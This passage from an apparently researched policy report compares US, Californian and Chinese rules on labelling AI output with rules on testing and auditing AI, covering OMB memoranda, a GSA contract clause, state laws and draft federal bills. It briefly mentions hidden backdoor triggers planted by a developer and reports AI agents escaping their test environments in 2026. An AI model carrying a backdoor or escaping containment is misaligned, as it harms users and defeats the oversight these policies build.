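M-24-18 also required vendors of agency-wide generative AI to give agencies documentation of their testing and red-teaming, and of how they had dealt with the problems they found. OMB encouraged agencies to ask for results on nine kinds of risk, including false content, dangerous recommendations and breaches of privacy. An agency could therefore accept red-teaming documentation that did not cover false answers. However, a separate term required vendors to follow best practices for preventing harmful content, including false content.

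### Eleven days in force

Agencies had to identify their existing high-stakes contracts by 1 November 2024 and make them comply with the testing terms by 1 December. The list of changes to those contracts did not include the watermark term.

M-24-18, dated 24 September 2024, applied to other AI contracts only if the agency invited bids at least 180 days later, from 23 March 2025, or used an option to extend an existing contract after 23 March. OMB rescinded the memorandum on 3 April, so the watermark term had been in general force for 11 days.

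Buying a chatbot for a whole department can easily take months from invitation to award, so few contracts, if any, can have gained the watermark term this way. Extending an existing contract is quicker, so a few agencies may have done that during those 11 days. Some contracts could also have included the term earlier, because new high-stakes contracts had to follow the whole memorandum from 1 December. For example, an agency that bought a general-purpose chatbot in January 2025, partly to help with benefit decisions, should have required the chatbot's realistic images to be marked.

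Agencies also had a reason to wait. On 23 January 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14179 gave OMB 60 days to revise the memorandum. That period ended on 24 March, one day after the general terms took effect. A contracting officer drafting an invitation to bid in February could expect the watermark term to be removed before anyone signed a contract.

Contracts for AI that affected people's rights or safety had the earlier date because an older memorandum on how agencies use AI had already set a December deadline for such uses. The requirement to hand over red-team documents took effect as late as the watermark term, so the dates do not show that Biden's officials cared more about tests than about watermarks.

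### What changed in April 2025

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, replaced M-24-18. It contains no terms on watermarks, signed metadata or any other way of marking AI output, and it gives no reason for leaving them out. It also omits several assurance terms that were in M-24-18.

| Contract term | M-24-18 (September 2024) | M-25-22 (April 2025) |
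|---|---|---|
| Marks on realistic AI audio, images and video | Required for agency-wide generative AI | No such term |
| Tests on data that the agency has defined | Required for high-stakes AI | Required for AI contracts generally |
| Papers on red-teaming | Required for agency-wide generative AI | No such term |
| Vendor's reports of serious AI incidents | Required for high-stakes AI where practicable, normally within 72 hours | No such term |
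| NIST tests of face recognition systems | Recommended where practicable | No such term |
| Agency's freedom to disclose test results | Contract may not restrict it | Contract may not restrict internal disclosure |

Some of the missing terms could return as advice, since OMB promised separate "playbooks" on generative AI and biometrics.

M-25-22 keeps testing with held-out data and extends it to AI contracts generally, so it can cover a tool that only summarises meeting notes. Agencies must also, to the greatest extent practicable, test the systems that bidders offer before choosing one. For instance, a benefits agency could put the same 500 hidden questions to three chatbots and compare the scores.

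The last row of the table shows a loss for outsiders. If an agency finds that a chatbot gets a fifth of its questions wrong, it can tell its own staff, but its contract may forbid it to tell the public. Other buyers, such as a state government or a hospital, would then have to discover the problem themselves.

OMB rescinded the old terms on 3 April 2025, but the new terms apply only to invitations to bid issued from 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memorandum. For almost six months, neither memorandum's testing terms applied to new invitations, though agencies could still include such terms. Contracts that agencies had already amended kept their testing terms.

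### American-made AI and contractors' use of AI

M-25-22 removed the rule about the origin of pictures but has two rules about other kinds of origin. One concerns the country where companies make AI systems, and the other concerns AI that contractors use in their own work.

The memorandum states that US policy is to buy American and to maximise the use of AI that companies develop and produce in the United States. It does not specify how American a system has to be. For example, it leaves unclear whether a product would count if a California company took a Chinese company's published model, trained it further in Nevada and sold the result to an agency.

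A model's country of origin is weak evidence of whether its answers are correct. The federal testing centre concluded that DeepSeek's models were easy to misuse based on test results that would have been just as informative about an American model. Origin may matter more for security, because a hostile developer could hide a trigger phrase that makes the model misbehave, and testers can only try the inputs they think of. It is therefore reasonable to ask who had the chance to hide one. The preference for American products also supports domestic industry, and better tests would not remove that motive.

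The rule on contractors' own use of AI is closer to a labeling rule. M-25-22 directs agencies to decide whether an invitation to bid should require contractors to disclose such use. If a consultancy hired to report on bridge safety drafted its report with a chatbot, for example, a disclosure might prompt officials to check the figures and references, but the memorandum does not require them to.

### Truthful and neutral answers

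On 23 July 2025, the day the White House published its AI Action Plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models (LLMs) that agencies buy:

- *Truth-seeking*: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
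- *Ideological neutrality*: a model must be nonpartisan, and its developer must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

OMB's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, put the order into practice on 11 December 2025. Every new invitation to bid for an LLM must include terms on the two principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. OMB also says they should amend existing contracts "to the extent practicable", at the latest before extending them. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB renews it.

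Unlike the EU's AI Act, M-26-04 requires ordinary chatbots to be accurate, but OMB has not said how often a model may be wrong. Every LLM makes some mistakes, so a strict reading of the requirement would rule out all of them, and a looser reading needs an error threshold.

Agencies must ask vendors for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which describes what users may and may not do with the model
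- a model, system or data card, a summary that often covers the training process, known risks and benchmark scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a channel through which users can report answers that violate the principles.

None of these documents establishes that a model is truthful. A tutorial explains how to use a chatbot, and a use policy lists what its developer forbids. The model card may contain test scores, but the developer chose the tests and may have trained the model on the questions. M-26-04 requires the model's answers to be truthful but checks this mainly through documents.

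If an agency thinks that its planned use calls for more, it may also request:

- the vendor's bias tests, with results and methods
- benchmark scores for accuracy, honesty and helpfulness
- information on system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers, and on filters and red-teaming
- features that make a model cite its sources
- details of any training outside the United States
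- details of any changes that the vendor made to comply with the rules of another government.

Under the last item, an American agency could ask a company to disclose that it watermarks its chatbot's text. If the company began watermarking because of Article 50, it has arguably changed its product to comply with a foreign regulation.

Among the optional evidence, a bias test is probably the most informative about neutrality. A common method uses *prompt pairs*, two questions that differ only in their political subject. A tester might ask for a short profile of a Republican senator and then for one of a Democrat with a similar record. Suppose that in 200 such pairs, the answers are equally favorable 158 times, favor one party 30 times and favor the other 12 times. If the chatbot had no leaning, the 42 uneven pairs would split like coin tosses, with an average of 21 on each side and a standard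 deviation of √(42 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.2. A count of 30 is 2.8 standard deviations above the average, and a split this lopsided would occur by chance in roughly one test in a hundred.

Such a test measures even-handedness and not truth. A chatbot that invented an equal number of scandals about both parties would pass it.

### Vendors as their own examiners

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy argues that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves. The Center has campaigned for years for stricter federal purchasing rules. Because OMB sets no minimum level of detail for the cards, vendors can fill them with generic statements. Hickok cites the card for xAI's Grok 4.1, which does not mention the word "bias". Although the memorandum is about bias, a card like that might still satisfy it.

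Hickok also points out, correctly, that M-26-04 does not mention independent evaluation. But the gap is narrower than Hickok suggests, because M-26-04 supplements M-25-22, under which an agency that buys an LLM must still secure the right to test it with its own data. However, no rule obliges the agency to use that right to check whether the model meets the two principles.

Existing contracts are a bigger weakness, because agencies must add the new terms to them only where "practicable". In September 2025, xAI agreed to supply Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency. Unless that deal is amended, the new terms need not apply to it until about March 2027, and the memorandum expires in December 2027.

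Hickok's case is less convincing on complaints. Hickok objects that users' reports of bad answers go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. But M-26-04 also requires every agency to set up a process for its own staff to report such answers. This still leaves out the public, who have no right to see the reports.

The strongest reason for a light burden is that many sellers know little about the models they sell. OMB notes that agencies often buy LLMs through resellers or as part of a larger software package. A reseller can pass on only what the developer chooses to share. OMB also tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights. Vendors can provide a use policy and a card with almost no extra work, because most large developers have already written them. A company that charges an agency less than a dollar also has little reason to pay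 for special tests.

Hickok replies that AI can threaten people's rights in ways that ordinary software does not, for instance when a faulty system ends someone's benefits. More than 20 public purchasing officials whom Hickok interviewed agreed that evaluations of AI should be independent. Their agreement is more persuasive because they would have to do part of the extra work.

The argument about burden is much stronger against paperwork than against government testing. When an agency tests a chatbot with its own questions, the vendor only has to provide access. Agency staff do most of the work, since they must write several hundred realistic questions, determine the right answers and grade the chatbot's replies.

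### The GSA contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates large contracts that other agencies can order from, so a standard clause in its contracts affects much of the government. In March 2026, the GSA published a draft clause on AI, 552.239-7001. It revised the draft in June and issued the clause in the autumn.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Clause in force since October |
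|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty on truthful answers | "Commercial efforts to ensure" them | "Ensure" them | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Neutrality | Required, with diversity policies as an example of dogma | Required, without the example | Mostly gone |
| Government's right to run its own tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractor must maximise use of AI under US control | Restricted, with exceptions for fully open models |
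| Contractor's liability for the cost of removing a failed system | No cap | Cap that the contracting officer sets | 25% of the order's value |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government the right to run automated tests of a contractor's system at any time, using questions it did not have to disclose, and required the contractor to provide the tools. These would be system tests with held-out data, covering truthfulness and safety as well as bias.

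The draft also required any system that searched for documents before answering to link to them and quote the relevant passages. An official who asked a chatbot about the notice period for ending a lease could then open the statute and confirm the answer within a minute. This is also a rule about origin, but it covers where the information came from, which helps far more with checking an answer than knowing that AI wrote it.

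GSA published its revised draft on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and invited comments until 3 August. The new draft was milder in most respects. But Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that it was stricter on the two principles, because it dropped the words "commercial efforts". Under the March wording, a reseller whose chatbot gave false answers could argue that it had done what is usual in the trade. The June draft required the reseller to "ensure" truthful answers, even if another company had built the model and would not let the reseller change it. However, the draft also required the government to reveal its test questions if it penalised a contractor for bias.

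Industry objected. The software trade association BSA called implementing the principles "infeasible" and wanted the clause to cover only LLM developers, not firms that build custom systems for the government. ACT (2026), a trade group for small technology companies, stressed the burden on small firms. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the other critics, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

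These groups have an interest in lighter terms, but they were right about the word "ensure". Nobody can yet build an LLM that is always truthful, so an honest company could not promise one. Requiring that promise would have attracted vendors willing to sign something they could not deliver. Vendors could meet a maximum error rate on a stated kind of question, and agencies could check it, but none of the three versions contains one.

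GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a *class deviation*, which changes its purchasing regulations ahead of formal rulemaking. The text became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to prioritize accuracy, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). They have seven days to tell the government about a material change that makes answers markedly less truthful. The government may suspend use of the model at any time. GSA planned to add the clause to its largest family of contracts on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

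The contractor's promise became weaker between June and October, but all three versions kept the government's right to test, which is more useful to a buyer. An agency that regularly asks a chatbot 500 hidden questions will learn how often it is wrong, whatever the contractor has promised. However, the clause does not require the government to run any tests.

It also does not define "unsolicited ideological content", which the government may test for. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that different people could understand this term very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology worries that an official could still use the wording on accuracy to put political pressure on a vendor, though he finds the final text much less open to this than the drafts. The government has good reason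 to keep its test questions secret, but not to leave "ideological content" vague, because knowing the definition would not let a vendor memorise the answers.

The rules on foreign AI changed the most. The March draft banned every foreign component, including small pieces of open-source software written jointly by programmers around the world. Under the final clause, contractors don't have to pass the restrictions on foreign control down to the suppliers of *fully open* models, whose architecture, weights, code and training data are all public. *Open-weight* models, which publish only their weights, do not get this exception. The distinction makes sense because outsiders can inspect a fully open model and so depend less on knowing who made it. They can test an open-weight model, but they cannot see what went into its training.

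In March, GSA proposed requiring contractors to disclose every AI system they used in performing a contract. The final clause does not apply to tools that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. It would therefore not require the consultancy with the report on bridges to disclose its chatbot, although the agency could add its own disclosure term.

### The Energy Department's version

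Individual agencies have to turn OMB's memoranda into contract terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, came about eight weeks after OMB's deadline and asks for considerably more than OMB's minimum. It covers purchases in which AI is a predominant part of what the department is buying. A purchase goes through these steps:

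1. Before inviting bids, the office that wants the system assesses its likely effects and classes it as low, moderate or high impact. A high-impact system needs written agreement from the department's chief AI officer, as well as legal and cybersecurity reviews.
2. The invitation to bid should state minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance, and require a plan for bias tests.
3. Before anyone uses the system, it must pass through validation tests for accuracy, bias, security and robustness.
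4. The contractor re-verifies at least once a year, unless the government sets another interval, that the system still meets the terms.

OMB's memorandum lacks the accuracy thresholds. An office buying a chatbot to answer questions about laboratory safety could require at least 95% correct answers on its own test. The letter does not set the figure, so a careless office could choose a very low one. It also does not specify who must run the validation tests.

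The standard contract clause attached to the letter is weaker than these steps. The contractor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers, but not that the answers are factual. It runs the bias tests itself, on questions the government has approved, and provides a summary on request. If the government reports repeated inaccuracies, the contractor must correct them at its own expense. The department can withhold payment if the contractor fails to remedy a serious breach.

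For now, the letter excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. The department says the rules are hard to apply to research. A large share of its scientific work with AI is therefore outside the new terms. The letter does not require watermarks, though bidders should describe the provenance of their data.

Practice elsewhere appears looser. According to Hickok, USAI.gov, a federal site that gives agencies access to several companies' models, stated that it had no guardrails beyond the providers' own. A coalition including Hickok's organisation told OMB that Grok violated the neutrality requirement, citing examples such as Holocaust denial, but the administration kept expanding its use of Grok. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told a Senate subcommittee that the consequences of selling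 the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but as of late March 2026 Hickok knew of no vendor that had faced any.

### Whether dropping watermarks freed effort for testing

OMB removed a watermark term from its federal purchasing rules for AI and kept a testing term in the same revision. This is the nearest thing in US policy to an experiment on whether watermark requirements crowd out testing. If the watermark term had been crowding out testing, agencies should have tested more after it was removed.

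The memoranda partly fit this prediction, because M-25-22 extended testing with agency data, previously limited to high-stakes systems, to AI contracts generally. But it also removed the provisions on red-team documents and incident reports, and the advice to have NIST test face recognition systems. An office that wanted to make room for assurance would hardly have cut those. OMB seems to have shortened the rules as a whole, in line with the new administration's wish for faster purchasing, and the watermark term was one of many cuts.

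Removing the watermark term also freed very little effort for testing. The term was in general force for only 11 days, and agencies had known for two months before that that OMB was about to revise it. Most of the work would have fallen on vendors, and the larger ones were going to need marking technology for the European market anyway, whereas tests with held-out data mainly take agency staff time. The two tasks overlapped only in a footnote, where OMB told agencies and vendors to keep assessing whether marks survived cropping, resizing and deliberate attacks. Agencies that took this seriously would have needed some of the same people who test chatbots, but few can have started.

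The number of evaluations agencies ran before and after April 2025, and the staff hours these took, would be much better evidence than the text of the memoranda. OMB has not published these figures, and agencies seldom release their test results.

The neutrality principle may now take up more of agency evaluation staff's time than watermarks ever did. A team that has to write prompt pairs about senators to test for neutrality has less time to write questions about benefit claims. Both are assurance work, but only the benefits questions can show whether a claimant will get the right answer.

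## California's laws and the bills in Congress

Purchasing rules apply only to companies that want to sell to the government, whereas a statute can bind a whole industry. One California statute requires AI companies to mark pictures, video and sound, and another requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Congress has passed no general law of either kind, although its members have proposed both.

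### The AI Transparency Act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in September 2024. A year later, AB 853 delayed the act's start from January to August 2026 and extended it to platforms and cameras. SB 1000 rewrote the act's first duties with immediate effect on 30 September 2026, eight weeks after they began. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the changes.

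| Who has the duty | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of generative AI that is publicly accessible in California | Embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that reads it | 2 August 2026, revised on 30 September |
| Large online platforms | Detect standard provenance data, show it to users and leave it in the file | 1 January 2027 |
| Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Have new devices record provenance by default, though users may get a way to turn it off | 1 January 2028 |

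The hidden disclosure must identify the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique number for the content, directly or through a link. It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. TechInformed notes that the duties do not cover text, so a chatbot's essay needs a watermark in the EU but not in California.

Each provider's tool has to recognise only that provider's own output. The original law called it an "AI detection tool", which suggested that it could tell whether any picture came from AI. SB 1000 gave it a more accurate name, "disclosure verification tool", and lets providers use another company's tool if it qualifies.

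SB 942 also required providers to let users add a visible label. SB 1000 removed that duty, so most Californians will learn where a picture came from only if a platform tells them. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the platform rules cover social media, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. Until January, these platforms may strip the metadata from uploaded pictures.

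SB 1000 also removed the threshold of a million monthly users for providers. Companies above and below the threshold were under different rules only from August to September, which is too short a time to detect any crowding out in their testing budgets.

The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for the penalty of $5,000 per day. A violation that lasts 200 days would cost $1 million, which is very little for a large AI company.

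Outsiders can check compliance quite easily. A journalist can generate a picture, crop it, upload it to the company's free tool and see whether the tool still finds the disclosure.

### The frontier safety law

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure that Biden's executive order used. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties:

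- They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects its models from theft.
- Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
- They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
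- They may not punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and they must give staff an anonymous way to report internally.

The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gives tenants the wrong notice period is far outside the law's scope. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

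Nobody has to check what the companies publish. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The auditor would have had access to everything reasonably needed for the audit, and the attorney general would have received the results. Legislators removed the audit requirement before passing the bill.

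The remaining law mainly requires documentation, though it also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a company's framework promises to test every model for help with biological weapons, and a manager skips the test to meet a release date. An employee on the safety team can tell the attorney general without losing their job. But if the company runs a badly designed test and everyone there believes the result, no employee will know there is a problem to report. An auditor who repeated the test might find the mistake.

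Newsom has since moved towards outside checks. In September 2026, after alarm over AI agents that had escaped their test environments, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, call for state safety standards, independent testing during training and after release, and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Most of this needs new legislation, and the next governor will decide whether to sign it because Newsom's term ends in January 2027.

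### Licensed independent verifiers

Few people have experience of auditing AI, which makes compulsory audits hard to staff. Several states have therefore considered approving private bodies, usually called *independent verification organisations*, to do the auditing. California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, changed a great deal before it became law.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would approve the verifiers | What they would verify | What a company would gain |
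|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, 2025 | Attorney general | Whether a model or application met the verifier's safety requirements | A presumption in court that it had taken reasonable care |
| June 2026 | A new state commission | Whether a system went well beyond the legal minimum on safety and reliability | No protection in court |
| Law signed in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | The right to have a court consider the audit |

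The early version of SB 813, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, offered certified developers the strongest protection. If an AI-controlled forklift injured a warehouse worker, the court would have presumed that a certified developer had been careful, and the worker would have had to rebut this. People who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway, which limits the change, but the presumption would have given weight to a certificate from a body that the developer had chosen and paid.

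Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) also forbids verifiers from accepting payment that depends on the result. This removes the most blatant conflict of interest, but a developer that dislikes a strict verifier can still hire a more lenient one the following year.

SB 813 does not require any company to hire a verifier. It also defines an audit narrowly, as an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems. An auditor could confirm that a company has a procedure for testing its chatbot without testing the chatbot itself. Verifiers must have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, so they could also offer system tests, but the law does not require companies to buy them.

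The trade association BSA opposed the bill even after amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its safety standards. It argued that California was approving auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit, and that the bill set no minimum experience for auditors. The second point is a good one, because a state designation will impress customers and juries whether or not the auditor deserves it. BSA also feared that companies would buy "voluntary" audits to protect themselves in court. That would be a cost for small firms, though people who want more testing would see it as an advantage. BSA recommends impact assessments instead, which companies can carry out themselves.

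Another trade group, TechNet, warned of a patchwork of state rules. The largest developers have been more welcoming. OpenAI is a member of BSA, yet it supported both SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from then on, bars unregistered people from doing the audits it covers.

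The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for verifiers, and SB 813 provides no money for this. California's requirement to mark AI output took effect more than a year before that deadline. The EU had a similar gap for a similar reason. C2PA and watermarks already existed, but the standards for judging an AI system did not.

A different law, SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, will introduce California's first compulsory independent AI audits. It covers companion chatbots, which are programs designed to act as a friend or partner. Operators must assess the risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits. No other state requires this, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

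Illinois has gone further than California in regulating the most capable models. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed a law in July that requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers. The law largely copies SB 53 but restores the audit requirement that California dropped. The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and reports whether it has substantially complied with the law, and the developer must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law. But developers write the framework they are audited against, so a company with low standards could pass.

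Other states have done less. According to PolicyRisk, a Virginia bill on verifiers became law only as an order to study whether a framework for them is feasible. Ohio's *H. B. No. 628* and a bill in the Minnesota Legislature would each create a licence for verifiers.

### From voluntary guidelines to release approval in Congress

In July 2024 senators introduced two bills, one on provenance and one on assurance. The provenance bill, the COPIED Act by Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich, would have had NIST develop standards for watermarks, provenance data and detection. Starting two years after enactment, companies that sold generative tools would have had to let users attach provenance data to their content. The bill would also have banned large platforms from removing that data, and banned anyone from training AI without the owner's consent on content that carried it. The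 Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and content owners could have enforced the law.

The VET AI Act, by John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, would have had NIST write guidelines for how developers and independent evaluators test AI systems. It would also have set up a committee to recommend qualifications for those evaluators. The guidelines would have been voluntary, so of the two bills, only the one on provenance would have bound companies.

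Neither bill reached a full Senate vote before that Congress ended in January 2025, and their sponsors reintroduced them later that year. Katz noted in August 2026 that the United States still had no general federal provenance law.

The supporters of testing do not seem to have seen provenance as a competing approach. Hickenlooper and Capito had also sponsored the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023. That bill, which also died, combined research on provenance standards with certification duties for the most consequential AI systems.

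Assurance proposals have since become much stronger. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year, according to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The verifier would assess whether the developer had followed its safety framework and, unlike the Illinois auditors, whether the framework was adequate.

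By December members had put forward three major proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in how far they would go beyond that:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could evaluate a model and stop it, but developers would have no fixed federal standard to meet beforehand.
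- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The developer would have to wait for a decision, whereas under a power to block it could go ahead unless the government stepped in.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

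The main provisions of these three bills address dangerous capabilities more than everyday mistakes, as Article 55 of the EU's AI Act does, and none requires AI output to be marked or labeled. All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place, unlike the executive order of December 2025, which set out to challenge state AI laws. None of the bills had become law by 4 December 2026.

### Votes on labels and votes on testing

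California is the best American test of whether a labelling law satisfies lawmakers who might otherwise have demanded more, because its legislature has dealt with both where AI output comes from and whether it is correct and safe three years in a row.

| Year | Provenance | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SB 942 signed | SB 1047, with safety protocols and compulsory audits, vetoed |
| 2025 | AB 853 signed | SB 53 signed without its audit |
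| 2026 | SB 1000 signed | SB 813, AB 1405 and SB 1119 signed |

The events of 2024 fit crowding out best. Newsom signed SB 942, the labelling law, and ten days later vetoed SB 1047, a much broader safety bill. His veto message praised other AI bills that the legislature had sent him that year, including ones on deepfakes and misinformation, so he may have felt that he had done enough. But his stated objection, which he could have made even if SB 942 had not existed, was that SB 1047 applied strict standards based on a model's size, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting.

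SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, comes closer to a trade of audits for disclosure. It requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise believe it was a person. An earlier version also required regular independent audits, but legislators removed them and kept the disclosure duty. However, they also removed audits from SB 53 and from a bill on medical AI in the same session, and neither of those contained a labelling duty that could have taken the audits' place. A better explanation, given in the committee's analysis, is that there was no framework for deciding who could audit AI and by what standards. Industry groups had complained that the auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent". A year later, SB 1119 brought back audits of companion chatbots.

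California thus became more willing to pass assurance laws after its first labelling law. The labelling law may not have caused this, since California is keen to regulate AI anyway, and the escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026 gave legislators a new reason to want audits. Illinois, which Katz does not list among the states with a provenance law like California's, passed an audit law too.

One state's record can establish little about whether labelling laws crowd out assurance laws. As a rough calculation, suppose a legislature as active as California's has a 70% chance of passing an assurance law in any year, whatever it has done about labels. It would pass one in both of the next two years 49% of the time. That figure would be 25% if a labelling law cut the yearly chance to 50%, and 81% if it raised the chance to 90%. California's two successes are therefore about twice as likely if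 labelling laws have no effect as if they cut the yearly chance to 50%, which is weak evidence against crowding out. The evidence is weaker still for anyone who thinks SB 53, without its audit, should not count as a success.

A fairer comparison would be between states where a labelling bill narrowly passed and states where one narrowly failed, because support for regulation was probably about equal in the two groups beforehand.

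## China's labelling and content-testing rules

A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must label the chatbot's output and test its answers for forbidden or harmful content. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, oversees both requirements.

### Visible labels and hidden metadata

The CAC and three other government bodies issued China's labelling measures in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the EU's marking duty. According to AGORA's translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), files of AI-generated content must carry hidden metadata. Output from services that could mislead the public, such as chatbots and face-swapping apps, also needs a visible label.

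A technical standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out what the labels must look like. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains that standards with the code "GB" have almost the force of law, while "GB/T" standards are only recommended. The main requirements are:

- Text needs words such as "AI-generated", or a small raised "AI", at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in between.
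- Pictures need such words at an edge or corner, with a height of at least 5% of the picture's shortest side. On a picture of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, that is 54 pixels.
- Video needs words of the same relative size from the first frame, for at least two seconds.
- Audio needs a spoken notice or the rhythm short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI".

A chatbot can instead show a permanent notice in its window.

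The metadata must name the company that generated the content and give the content a unique number. The standard reserves a field for protecting this information against tampering but does not require companies to use it. Someone could therefore edit an unprotected label without breaking a signature, whereas editing C2PA metadata would break one. The measures prohibit malicious changes to labels and tools for making such changes.

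Watermarks are optional, although they are harder to strip than metadata. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technology bureau, defends this choice in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). He writes that many small and medium-sized platforms lack the technical skill watermarking requires.

Users can also ask for a copy without the visible label. The provider must first state in its service agreement that the user is then responsible for labelling, and must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. An advertising agency could get a picture without the visible label for a poster, and the authorities could still use the logs to find out who asked for it.

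### What platforms must do

Social media and video platforms must check uploaded files for metadata. What they tell viewers depends on what they find:

| What the platform finds | Notice to viewers | Code in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata stating that AI generated the content | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No such metadata, but the uploader declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
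| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |
| None of these | None | None |

In the first three cases, the platform also adds its own name and a reference number to the metadata.

Users must declare AI content when they post it, and the rules rely heavily on their honesty. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes detection by platforms as mandatory, whereas Yu writes that it is not. Yu's reading fits the text of the rules better, because a platform must warn viewers about suspected AI content only after it has noticed signs of AI generation. If someone strips the metadata from a fabricated video of a flood and posts it without a declaration, a platform with a poor detector may show it without a warning.

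Yu reports that the main AI services labelled more than 150 billion items in the first four months, and that the main platforms added notices to more than 220 million. People never post most chatbot replies, so the gap doesn't show that platforms missed most AI content. Yu also writes that labels have left less room for false information, but gives no measurement of this.

### The content test, step by step

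China began writing its content tests before it issued the labelling measures. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the technical document TC260-003 on 29 February 2024, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Providers were to use the technical document to assess the safety of their own services (AGORA, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*).

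Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since 1 November 2025. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) translates the current text, which lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Examples |
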